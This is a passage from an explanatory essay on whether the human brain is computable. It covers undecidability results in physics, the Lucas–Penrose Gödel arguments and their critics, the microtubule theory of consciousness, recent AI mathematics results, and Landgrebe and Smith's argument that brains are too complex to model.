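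Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 that the result depends on how one measures the closeness of two waves. Pour-El and Richards counted a starting shape as computable if a program can approximate its heights. But two shapes can agree in height to within a billionth of a metre and still have very different slopes, and a wave's energy depends on its slopes. Weihrauch and Zhong proved that if the program must also approximate the slopes, or if closeness means a small difference in energy, then a Turing machine can compute the later wave from the earlier one. In the example, the starting shape already had an uncomputable slope before the wave equation was applied, so no program could meet this stricter requirement.

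The example also needs infinitely many ripples. If r is in metres, the 36th ripple has a wavelength of about 10<sup>−10</sup> m, roughly the width of an atom. Sound waves in matter cannot be that short, and a wave made of only the first 36 ripples is computable.

### The spectral gap

The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next level up. Whether a material has a gap largely determines how it behaves at low temperatures. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no program can determine for every material whether it has a gap, even among simple models in which particles sit on a square grid and interact only with their neighbours.

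"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" gives a rule for the forces between neighbours for each whole number n. As the grid grows without limit, the model has an energy gap of at least 1, in its own units, if a universal Turing machine stops on input n, and no gap if the machine never stops.

Their construction uses Richard Feynman's idea that the lowest-energy state of a quantum system can contain the whole history of a computation. Cubitt and colleagues added a small energy penalty for any history in which the machine stops. For a single computation, this penalty shrinks toward zero as the grid grows, so they combined the quantum system with a pattern of tiles that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes. Each square carries its own copy of the computation. If the machine stops, every square large enough for it to finish adds to the penalty, and the total grows without limit.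 They then coupled this system to one that has no gap. If the machine stops, the penalty raises the gapless system's energy levels and leaves a gap.

A computer can still calculate the energy levels of a particular finite grid, since they come from a finite table of numbers. But it can't tell in general what happens as the grid grows for ever. A grid might show no sign of a gap at any size that anyone can study and then develop one at a larger size, and no computable formula gives an upper limit on that size.

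Johannes Bausch and others later extended the theorem to chains of particles. In their model, markers divide the chain into segments in which computations run, and each segment slightly lowers the chain's energy. This reduction shrinks extremely quickly with segment length, and for six particles it is at most 2<sup>−64</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>−20</sup>. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) adds a tiny energy penalty for each marker. However small this penalty is, it outweighs the reduction for all segments beyond some length. A computer can then answer the question for every n by checking chains up to a fixed critical size, so the problem becomes decidable.

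This suggests that small imperfections in a real material could remove the undecidability. But the proof covers only one family of models and one kind of disturbance. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia note that Bausch and his co-authors argued their construction would still work under certain other small changes.

### A particle with an undecidable future

A system with very few parts can have the same problem. Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that a single particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces can simulate any Turing machine.

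The particle's position stores the machine's tape. The binary digits of one coordinate represent the symbols to the right of the machine's head, and those of another represent the symbols to the left. When the head moves one square to the right, the first coordinate doubles and drops its leading digit, while the second halves and gains that digit as its own leading digit. The particle eventually enters a certain region if and only if the machine eventually stops. No program can determine whether this will happen for every starting position, even when the position is known exactly. Ordinary chaos is less severe, because it prevents prediction only when there is some error in the starting position.

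Storing a tape this way takes extraordinary precision. If each coordinate covers one metre, the fiftieth square of the tape corresponds to a distance of about 10<sup>−15</sup> m, roughly the radius of a proton. Any larger disturbance would change the tape's contents.

A computer can still work out where Moore's particle will be after any given number of steps by running the Turing machine for that many steps. The undecidable question is whether the particle will *ever* reach the region. Similarly, a universal machine can simulate any Turing machine step by step, but no program can tell in general which ones will stop.

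Step 3 requires only the step-by-step kind of computability, and for a human lifetime at most. If a brain is computable in this way, a simulation run until the simulated person dies will show even whether that person ever says a certain word, or give the probability if chance plays a part.

Step 3 does not require a computation to finish by any particular time, so it is unaffected by a puzzle about self-prediction that may seem to bring the difficulty back. If a person's behaviour is both determined and computable, she could apparently compute what she is about to do and then do something else. Kurt Gödel concluded that a complete theory of human behaviour might exist but that no mischievous person would ever learn it. Calude and colleagues, who report his remark, reply that a computation may be too slow to serve as a prediction. If a universal computer could predict the result of every computation,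 including its own, in less time than the computation takes, it could predict its own fastest run for some result and so produce that result even faster, which is a contradiction. Some predictions must therefore arrive too late for anyone to defy them.

### Randomness

A random process that went on for ever, such as the decay of an endless supply of radium, would almost certainly produce an uncomputable sequence. Deterministic laws could also produce one if they started from an uncomputable value. Calude and colleagues point out that if physical quantities can take any value in a continuous range, a value drawn at random from that range is uncomputable with probability one.

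A computer with a random source can reproduce the statistics of a random process, but not its exact sequence of outcomes. Reproducing the statistics is enough to match an ability, because an ability depends on how well someone does over many occasions.

A goalkeeper might dive left for 60% of penalties and right for the rest, choosing at random so that kickers can't guess. A simulated goalkeeper with the same frequencies and reflexes would save as many penalties on average. But it would choose the same side as the original only 52% of the time, and it would match a sequence of 20 dives about twice in a million attempts. An exact physical copy of the goalkeeper would do no better if the choices are truly random. A simulation therefore can't reliably predict what one person will do next.

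Randomness might still help a brain to compute something that no Turing machine can, but only if the probabilities involved are uncomputable. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro showed in 1956 that a random source with computable probabilities does not enlarge the set of functions a machine can compute. If a coin's probability of landing heads were an uncomputable number, a machine could estimate more and more of its digits by tossing the coin repeatedly.

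This method is very slow, because a machine needs about 4<sup>k</sup> tosses to find k binary digits of the probability. A hundred billion neurons, each firing a thousand times a second for a century, would provide about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> events. Even if all these events had the same uncomputable probability, they would be enough to find only about 39 digits, and a programmer who knew those digits could put them in the program.

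### An argument that the universe cannot be simulated

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, drew a much stronger conclusion from undecidability. They argued that no computer could simulate the universe. The news site Castanet told its readers that the research had "mathematically proven" this. The argument has five steps:

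1. A complete algorithmic theory of physics, including quantum gravity, would be a formal system, with a list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them.
2. Such a system would be consistent and able to express arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem some true statements in its language would have no proof.
3. Some of these unprovable truths are physical facts, for example about the microscopic states of black holes.
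4. A complete theory must therefore add a non-algorithmic ingredient that settles which statements are true, and this ingredient exists in nature.
5. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave that ingredient out.

Faizal and colleagues support the second step with two more results. Alfred Tarski proved that such a system cannot define truth for its own statements, and Gregory Chaitin proved a limit related to complexity. Faizal and colleagues also cite the spectral gap theorem as evidence that undecidable phenomena occur in physics.

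The main published criticism concerns the inference from limits on proof to limits on simulation. Redden (2025) argues in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short preprint written as an independent project, that a computer can carry out rules without being able to prove every truth about where they lead. His example is the Game of Life, which can imitate any Turing machine. No program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will settle down, yet any laptop can calculate the next grid. Redden concludes that undecidability would prevent a simulation only if nature had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next.

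This objection seems decisive against the argument as it stands. Gödel's theorem limits what can be derived from axioms, but a simulator only has to apply the laws to a system's present state, not derive all the truths about the system. Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, makes a similar distinction about general relativity. He argues that the theorems about singularities, the places where the theory breaks down, show that certain models of spacetime are incomplete, not that the world contains objects called singularities.

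The fourth step has a separate problem. Faizal and colleagues define the added ingredient so that no algorithm can capture it, which makes the fifth step true by definition, but they still need evidence that nature contains such an ingredient. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted on the blog Skeptophilia, objects that the paper assumes its main premise: "We have never measured any quantity that is provably uncomputable." The spectral gap theorem doesn't provide such a measurement, since it concerns grids that grow without limit.

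Faizal and colleagues also state Chaitin's result too strongly. Chaitin proved that a theory cannot prove, of any particular string of symbols, that its complexity exceeds a certain bound. They write instead that a theory can't decide any sentence whose complexity exceeds a certain bound. One counterexample is the sentence stating that a particular random number with a billion digits equals itself. The sentence is as complex as the number, but any ordinary theory of arithmetic proves it.

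Other physicists expect quantum gravity to be computable. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, imagines someone encoding a message in entangled particles, throwing them into a black hole, and decoding the radiation that comes out. He holds that a Turing machine could compute anything this process could, because quantum computers can simulate any quantum system and Turing machines can slowly simulate quantum computers. That is also a conjecture, because nobody has a tested theory of quantum gravity. Even if Faizal and colleagues are right about the universe as a whole, a brain could still be computable, unless it used the non-algorithmic part.

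### Whether a brain could be such a case

The physical examples above all depend on conditions that a brain doesn't meet. The uncomputable wave needs arbitrarily fine ripples, the spectral gap theorem needs a grid that grows without limit, and Moore's particle needs unlimited precision and time. A brain has about 1.5 kg of matter, works at 37 °C, where molecules constantly jostle one another, and lasts about a century.

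Bekenstein's limit implies that a brain has only finitely many distinguishable states. If so, and if the rules for moving between them are known, then whether one state ever leads to another is decidable, even over an unlimited future. A computer with enough memory could list which states can follow which and trace the paths between them.

Noise can also restore computability. Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas showed in 2012 that some simple systems have long-run statistics that no program can compute, and that adding a small amount of random noise makes those statistics computable. The noise makes such a system's next move harder to predict, but it also blurs the fine detail in which the system would otherwise store a Turing machine's tape.

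These results assume that the brain's laws are of the kinds physicists already know, so they do not prove that brains are computable. An undiscovered law could be uncomputable at every step, and noise would not help if the law also governed the noise. Roger Penrose has proposed that the brain uses such physics, mainly because of an argument from Gödel's theorem and what mathematicians seem able to understand.

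## The case from Gödel's theorem that minds exceed computers

Penrose, a mathematician and physicist at Oxford, thinks mathematicians can recognise truths that no program could reach. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas had already argued in 1961 that this limit applies to machines but not to minds. Both arguments start from two theorems that Gödel published in 1931.

### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system has axioms and rules exact enough for a computer to check any supposed proof. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only truths. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can prove something false.

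By the first theorem, no consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth. Gödel gave each formula and proof a code number, which turned facts about proofs into facts about numbers. For any such system F, he could then write a sentence of arithmetic, G(F), that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in F".

If F proved G(F), the proof would have a code number, and the arithmetic in F would be enough to check it. F would then also prove that G(F) has a proof, which contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, G(F) has no proof in F. G(F) is then true, because it states that it has no proof in F.

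The second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The previous paragraph shows that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and a logician can write out that reasoning as a proof inside F. If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G(F), which the first theorem rules out. A stronger system may prove F's consistency, but it will have its own unprovable sentence.

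These sentences are closely related to the halting problem. A program could list F's theorems and stop if it reached 0 = 1. F is consistent if and only if this program never stops. Penrose's argument needs only sentences of this type, which state that a particular computation never stops. He calls them P-sentences.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

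1. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has a definite set of starting assumptions and types of operation.
2. Someone could write these down as the axioms and rules of a formal system F. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of F.
3. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce G(F).
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
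5. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

An obvious reply is to add G(F) to the machine's axioms. Lucas answered that this makes a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help either, because a finite rule generates the whole infinite list, and the system that includes this rule has another Gödel sentence.

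Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who finds a question one machine fails on has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat them all at once, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must eventually say which one. He conceded that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect and that the question they fail on is "niggling, even trivial", but he held that one difference is enough to show that minds and machines are not the same.

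Lucas also accepted that people might one day create a mind out of valves and relays, if the result became so complex that nobody could predict it from its parts. He would then no longer call it a machine. But if every valve and relay follows computable rules, so does the whole system, however complex it is, and his argument would apply to it as well.

### Knowing that the system is consistent

The fourth step is the weak point. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To assert G(F) outright, the person has to know that F is consistent. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, and most later criticism builds on it.

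Mathematicians have good reasons to trust Peano arithmetic, but a system that captured everything a person could ever prove would be very different. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that such a system might be too complicated for anyone to find its Gödel sentence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. If its description contained one number for each of the roughly 10<sup>14</sup> connections in a brain, someone reading ten numbers a second without sleeping would need about 300,000 years to finish. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could share the reading, but no program can tell in general which systems are consistent, and anyone who trusts an inconsistent one will assert a false Gödel sentence.

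Chalmers (1995) argues in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that if neuroscientists discovered which formal system F a brain follows, they would be using information from outside F. F together with a brain scan may well establish more than F alone, and Gödel's theorem does not forbid that.

C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that people have similar limits, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody would conclude that Lucas has a different kind of mind from the rest of us.

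Lucas's argument also needs a mathematician with unlimited time. A real person produces a finite amount of mathematics, which a program could contain, as David Boyer pointed out in 1983. Lucas answered that his argument concerns what a person could do, not what he happens to do. But if Bekenstein's limit is correct, a finite table can list all of the brain's possible responses, including those it never gives. Step 4 of the computability argument concerns only such finite brains. Gödel's theorem therefore cannot refute that step without a further premise about what brains would do if they never wore out.

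### Machines that make mistakes

Turing gave a different answer in a 1947 lecture. He said that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent, but that the theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine may be if it sometimes makes mistakes. Putnam similarly suggested to Lucas that humans might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence.

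Lucas thought that people's inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". An inconsistent system would prove any statement, whereas people who notice a contradiction in their beliefs give something up. He considered a machine that hides its contradictions, such as by discarding the longer of two conflicting proofs, but rejected it as a model of the mind because it would accept a form of argument at one time and reject it at another for no good reason.

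He was right that people correct themselves, but machines can too, and this lets them settle on sets of truths they could not otherwise list. Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, studies machines that can withdraw what they have asserted. A program that can't remove entries from its list can't list exactly the equations that have no whole-number solution. But a program that can remove them can list every equation, search for a solution to each, and remove an equation if it finds one. In the long run, the equations left on the list are exactly those with no solution, although in general an observer could never be sure which entries were final.

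A machine that can withdraw statements still has limits. Savelyev proves that if the statements it never withdraws include Peano arithmetic and are 1-consistent, they leave some arithmetical truth unproved. Being 1-consistent is a slightly stronger condition than being consistent. It means that if the statements imply that some number has a checkable property, they don't also imply, for each number in turn, that it lacks the property.

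These machines help to answer a question that Penrose (1996) put to his critics. He accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, but says they can recognise and correct them by an ideal standard. He asks how a purely computational being could strive towards a standard that lies beyond computation. The equation program approaches an uncomputable set by searching and withdrawing, without any special access to the set.

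The reliability of mathematicians' own standard can also be disputed. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it only eleven years later. Penrose rightly counts this as a correctable error, but mathematicians who accepted the proof in 1885 had no way to tell that this was one of the convictions they would have to give up.

### Penrose's version of 1994

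In his book *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose first concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find truths. Chalmers agrees. If a sound system F captures our reasoning, we can't establish by that reasoning that F is sound. Penrose has difficulty ruling out that our reasoning follows a sound algorithm whose soundness we cannot establish.

He thinks this is far-fetched. Mathematicians accept only steps they can see to be valid, so he would expect them to recognise the axioms and rules of F as valid too. Chalmers answers that a simulation of a brain would not come as a neat list of axioms. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but those rules might be as complicated as the brain itself.

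Penrose also doubts that natural selection could have produced an algorithm able to handle advanced set theory, which was of no use to our remote ancestors. He suggests that selection instead favoured a general capacity for understanding. That seems plausible, but a general capacity to learn and to check arguments might be computational.

The book also contains a second argument, which most reviewers missed. A mathematician considers a formal system F and reasons like this:

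1. Suppose that F captures all the methods of proof available to her.
2. Her methods are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the added assumption that F captures her methods. On the supposition, this assumption is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But she has just derived G(F′) from F's methods and the added assumption, so F′ ought to be able to prove it.
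6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her methods. Since F could be any formal system, none does.

The argument avoids Benacerraf's objection because she doesn't have to examine F or discover that it describes her. Chalmers found no obvious flaw in it and took it much more seriously than the first argument. He eventually concluded that the problem was in the second step, where the mathematician relies on knowing that she is sound.

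Building on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, Chalmers showed that a reasoner who is certain that her beliefs are consistent will contradict herself, and his argument doesn't mention computers. Let H be the sentence "she does not believe H". If she believed H, she would believe that she believes it and also that she doesn't, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. She can work this out herself, so if she is certain that her beliefs are consistent, she concludes that she does not believe H. But that conclusion is H, so she now believes it and has contradicted herself. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound, but can't know it with complete certainty.

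Penrose replied that the trouble disappears if the mathematician's assertions are restricted to P-sentences. He imagined a system that asserts exactly the true P-sentences, though no computer could do this. Such a system can regard itself as sound without contradiction, because H is not a P-sentence for that system.

His reply is correct but limited. For a computer program, "this program never prints H" *is* a P-sentence, so the contradiction returns. Nobody, therefore, can be both a computer and certain of her own soundness in the way the argument requires. But she could avoid the contradiction by giving up either assumption, and the imaginary system is no evidence that humans resemble it. A robot could also follow Penrose's six steps, and it would wrongly conclude that it was not a robot.

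Savelyev gives a general reason to expect a mistake in the argument. Penrose's method takes a description of a machine and produces a sentence the machine can't prove. Every step is computable, so it is hard to see how the method could show that the person applying it does something uncomputable. Savelyev credits the philosopher Peter Koellner with finding the specific error.

Penrose warns that doubting the soundness of mathematical reasoning threatens all of science, since science depends on mathematics. But people can trust arithmetic and calculus without vouching for everything a human mind might ever find convincing.

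The logician Solomon Feferman found technical mistakes in the book, which Penrose accepted while maintaining that his main argument survived them. Feferman also asked what an "idealised" mathematician meant. Savelyev shows why this matters with the equation program, which is computable. Its output becomes uncomputable only when the program is idealised by letting it run for ever and keeping only the answers it never withdraws. So an actual human's brain could be computable even if an idealised human's mathematics were not.

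### A contest with one's own program

Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of human intelligence*, had earlier tried to reach Lucas's conclusion without using Gödel's theorem. In his thought experiment, a man sits in an isolated room with a computer and has to name a whole number. An experimenter gives him a program and claims that it computes the number he will name, even taking into account his use of the computer. He wants to prove her wrong, and it seems he only has to run the program and add one to its prediction.

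But the program has to simulate him running the program, so it may never finish. Savelyev's subject therefore works out what the program would predict he says if his computer produced nothing in the time he was willing to wait. If his reasoning is sound, that must be the program's actual prediction, so he computes it and adds one. If even this takes too long, he answers at once, and his response time no longer matches the one the program implies.

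Savelyev calls the subject "sane" if he answers whenever he can refute the experimenter, contradicts any prediction he knows, and asserts that he is sound. Soundness here requires only that, if the experimenter's claim is true, the computation he picks is equivalent to her program. The theorem is that no sane subject can be both sound and computable, response times included. Savelyev concluded that some human thinking is uncomputable, because he could not believe that people are unsound even in this limited sense.

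However, if engineers built a robot that met the conditions for sanity, it would be unsound by the same theorem, and nobody would infer that it was uncomputable. To conclude that a human is uncomputable, we need independent evidence that the human is sound where the robot is not. Savelyev's subject offers his conscious experience and the success of mathematics, but these support mathematics in general much better than they support his reasoning about a program that describes him.

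### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human could ever solve. Lucas believes that Gödel rejected the second possibility. But Gödel did not claim that his theorem rules it out, and it is not absurd that some problems should be permanently beyond us.

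Logicians generally accept this either/or but deny that the theorem settles which side is true. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, attributes this view to Gödel and other leading logicians and defends it with general theorems. These theorems imply, among other things, that the arithmetic a mind would produce by Lucas's method is inconsistent. Savelyev (2022) also ends with an either/or, about all the mathematics humanity would prove in unlimited time. If that body of mathematics includes Peano arithmetic and is 1-consistent, then either human brains use uncomputable processes or there is an arithmetical truth that humanity will never prove.

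### Why Penrose needs new physics

If Penrose were right about mathematicians, step 3 of the computability argument would be false of brains, and he would need to explain the physics involved. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, because a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though slowly, so even a brain with a quantum computer in every neuron would be computable. Calude and colleagues quote Penrose's conclusion that a radical new theory "of an essentially non-computational character" is needed.

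He looks for it in the collapse of a superposition to a single outcome, which standard quantum theory treats as random. Penrose proposes that gravity causes this collapse. A mass in a superposition of two places would bend spacetime in two ways at once, and he thinks such a state is unstable and lasts for a time of about

τ ≈ ħ / E

where E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, E has to be about 4 × 10<sup>−33</sup> joules. Larger masses collapse sooner, which would explain why nobody sees a chair in two places.

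The formula is computable, and the uncomputability comes from an additional proposal about which outcome occurs. The Wikipedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument* describes the choice of outcome as neither random nor algorithmic, and attributes it to an influence in the finest structure of spacetime. To explain mathematical insight, this influence would also have to favour brain states that correspond to mathematical truths, because an uncomputable process without that connection would help a mathematician no more than chance would.

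### Microtubules

Stuart Hameroff, an American anaesthetist, suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, which are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide, made of the protein tubulin, that help cells keep their shape and transport materials. In the 1990s, he and Penrose developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction. In this theory, tubulins in many neurons enter a shared superposition, gravity collapses it, and the outcome influences when the neurons fire. Each collapse is supposed to be a moment of conscious experience.

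Critics doubted from the start that such states could survive in a brain. The vision scientist Stanley Klein wrote in 1995 that brain tissue is too warm and its proteins too floppy for them to survive, and he noted that even Penrose treats the firing of neurons as a classical process. In reply to another attack, by the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland, Penrose and Hameroff called its arguments "highly misleading".

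In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how long superpositions could last in the brain. A superposition is lost when surrounding particles in effect record which state the system is in, a process called decoherence. He calculated that a neuron both firing and not firing would lose its superposition in about 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds, and that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds. Brain activity related to thought takes a thousandth to a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times as long.

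Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model, with charges spread much further apart than in theirs. They calculated that the superposition would last 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, it would have to last at least 250 times as long. They suggested that ordered water and charged layers around the microtubules might preserve it for that long, but they had not measured this in living neurons.

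Recent experiments have given the theory's supporters some encouragement. In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported that microtubules in solution fluoresce more efficiently than separate tubulins, as expected if many molecules absorb and emit ultraviolet light collectively. This quantum effect, called superradiance, occurred at room temperature. The same year, Michael Wiest's group gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took about 69 seconds longer on average to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. In a 2025 review, Wiest argued that results like these support a quantum theory of consciousness.

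The rat experiment suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but a drug that changes a neuron's skeleton could affect the neuron's behaviour in many classical ways. The fluorescence experiment is better evidence of a quantum effect. But that effect, superradiance, is a collective emission of light, which is very different from a superposition lasting 25 milliseconds across many neurons. The researchers also modelled it on a computer using standard quantum theory, so if brains use superradiance, they are using something computable.

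Some versions of the proposed gravitational collapse imply that collapsing particles give off faint radiation. In 2020, physicists at the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy reported less of it than the simplest version of a model by Lajos Diósi and Penrose predicts. Penrose's own proposal need not involve such radiation, so he can still defend it. Even if an experiment confirmed gravitational collapse, it would not show whether the outcomes are random or uncomputable, and no experiment has yet produced evidence for the latter.

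The microtubule theory could be true even though the Gödel argument fails. *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, by the mathematician Rudy Rucker, dismisses the argument as "a thoroughly dead horse" but treats the idea of a quantum brain as a separate question. But without the Gödel argument, there is little reason to expect any quantum process in the brain to be uncomputable.

### What machines now do in mathematics

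Penrose chose mathematics as the field where human understanding most clearly goes beyond computation, and programs have recently become very good at it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a collection of problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. The two scores are for slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, revised it to deal with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026).

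A correct answer on such a test doesn't need a proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) is more relevant because it accompanied 722 manuscripts by a model the company has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. A successful check makes a faulty step very unlikely, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors. The manuscripts appeared on 6 October 2026, so outside mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them.

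None of this refutes Penrose's claim about what is possible in principle. For any finite collection of theorems, there is a program that can produce it, and Lucas said in 1961 that a machine could reproduce any particular piece of mental behaviour. The proofs in Lean all belong to one formal system, and if that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence it can't prove.

But working mathematicians rarely need such sentences. They can prove nearly all published theorems from the standard axioms of set theory. When they go further and assert that those axioms are consistent, they rely on a century of use without a contradiction and on an intuitive picture of what sets are. A program can add the same assertion to its axioms, and its programmers can give the same reasons for doing so. Matching mathematicians at mathematics therefore doesn't require a machine to do anything that Gödel's theorem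 rules out.

The recent results do count against practical forecasts based on the argument. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, McCarthy (1995) read Penrose's books as claiming that nobody could build an artificial mind without new physics. If that claim implies that computers would stay well behind mathematicians on hard problems, the FrontierMath scores are strong evidence against it, since Astra runs on ordinary computer chips. A supporter of Penrose can answer that the program solves the problems without understanding them, but this is no longer a claim about what the machine can do. Savelyev had already accepted in 2018 that computable AI might pass Turing tests, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. He held only that for any particular program, some human would eventually give an answer that the program did not.

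## The case that brains are too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever build a machine as intelligent as a human. They accept that brains obey the laws of physics, but they deny that people can turn those laws into a description of a brain that a computer could run. Unlike Penrose, they don't think the brain uses undiscovered, uncomputable physics.

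### The argument in their own terms

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, argue as follows:

1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system, people need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
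5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate it, and AGI is impossible.

The neurocognitive system is the brain and the rest of the central nervous system. The premises about modelling matter even to the many people who doubt that AGI requires an emulation. If those premises are true, nobody will ever carry out the simulation that the computability argument describes.

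Landgrebe and Smith require the model to be "synoptic" and "adequate". The philosopher Jonathan Simon quotes their definitions in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). A synoptic model is one that people can use to engineer a system or emulate its behaviour. An adequate model may contain errors, as long as they don't matter for its purpose. The London Underground map, for example, is adequate for planning a change of trains, although it gets the distances wrong.

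Landgrebe and Smith use "impossible" to mean that mathematics rules out a solution, as it does for the halting problem. This is a stronger claim than saying that today's technology isn't good enough, or even that a model would break a law of physics. They also compare building an AGI to building a perpetual motion machine.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, explain that computers run algorithms and that algorithms implement mathematical models. If they are right that brains are too complex to model, more computing power won't help, because a faster computer still gives wrong answers without an adequate model.

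Their book cites the state of neuroscience as evidence, noting that the standard textbook, *Principles of Neural Science*, has almost no mathematics in its 1,696 pages. This is weak evidence, because other textbooks, such as Peter Dayan and Larry Abbott's *Theoretical Neuroscience*, consist largely of equations for neurons and networks. But those equations describe parts of brains, and nobody has a tested set for a whole human brain.

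### Seven features of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A system can be complicated without being complex in this sense. A computer chip has billions of transistors, but it is a logic system because engineers designed it to follow known rules.

Their book lists seven features of complex systems, which Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, summarises. The examples in this table are only illustrations:

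| Feature | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Parts come and go, and can begin to interact in new ways | Connections between neurons form and disappear |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part play different roles | An enzyme alters a protein |
| Force overlay | Several basic forces of physics act together | Gravity and electrical forces both affect the flow of blood |
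| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the possible states don't predict the system's path | A childhood accident changes the rest of a life |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | The brain runs on sugar and oxygen from the blood |
| Context dependence | The system's boundary and its possible states keep changing | Food becomes part of the body |
| Chaos | Tiny differences grow into large ones | A small disturbance changes next month's weather |

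Brains clearly have several of these features. Simon is less sure whether force overlay occurs in brains in any sense that matters, and whether healthy brains are chaotic or only close to chaotic.

Chaos and non-ergodicity sound like the most serious obstacles to a simulation, and both occur in systems simple enough to work through by hand.

### A forecast that fails after 33 steps

A standard example of chaos is the rule, or map, that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) and is then applied again to each result. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943 and 0.0225.

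Trigonometry shows why. Any number between 0 and 1 is the squared sine of some angle θ, and if x = sin²θ, then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

Each step therefore doubles the angle and any error in it. The error in x also roughly doubles, on average. An error of 10<sup>−10</sup> grows to 2<sup>33</sup> × 10<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.86, after 33 steps. Since x can only range from 0 to 1, the forecast is then worthless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten steps.

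The map is still computable. If the starting value is exactly 0.3, a program that keeps a little over 300 decimal digits can find the thousandth value. But a forecaster who starts from a measurement can't do this, because no instrument gives 300 digits.

The error also leaves the long-run statistics unchanged. From almost any starting value, x spends about 20% of the steps below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only 13% between 0.4 and 0.6. A program that starts with the wrong tenth digit will give the wrong value at step 40, but over a long run it will produce the same percentages.

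A simulation of a chaotic brain could likewise have the right abilities without following the original's exact path. Landgrebe and Smith overlook this in their book when they claim that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality" (quoted in William Rapaport's 2024 *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*). The map shows that a model's results can deviate exponentially from the original's path while its statistics remain correct.

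### A gamble with two averages

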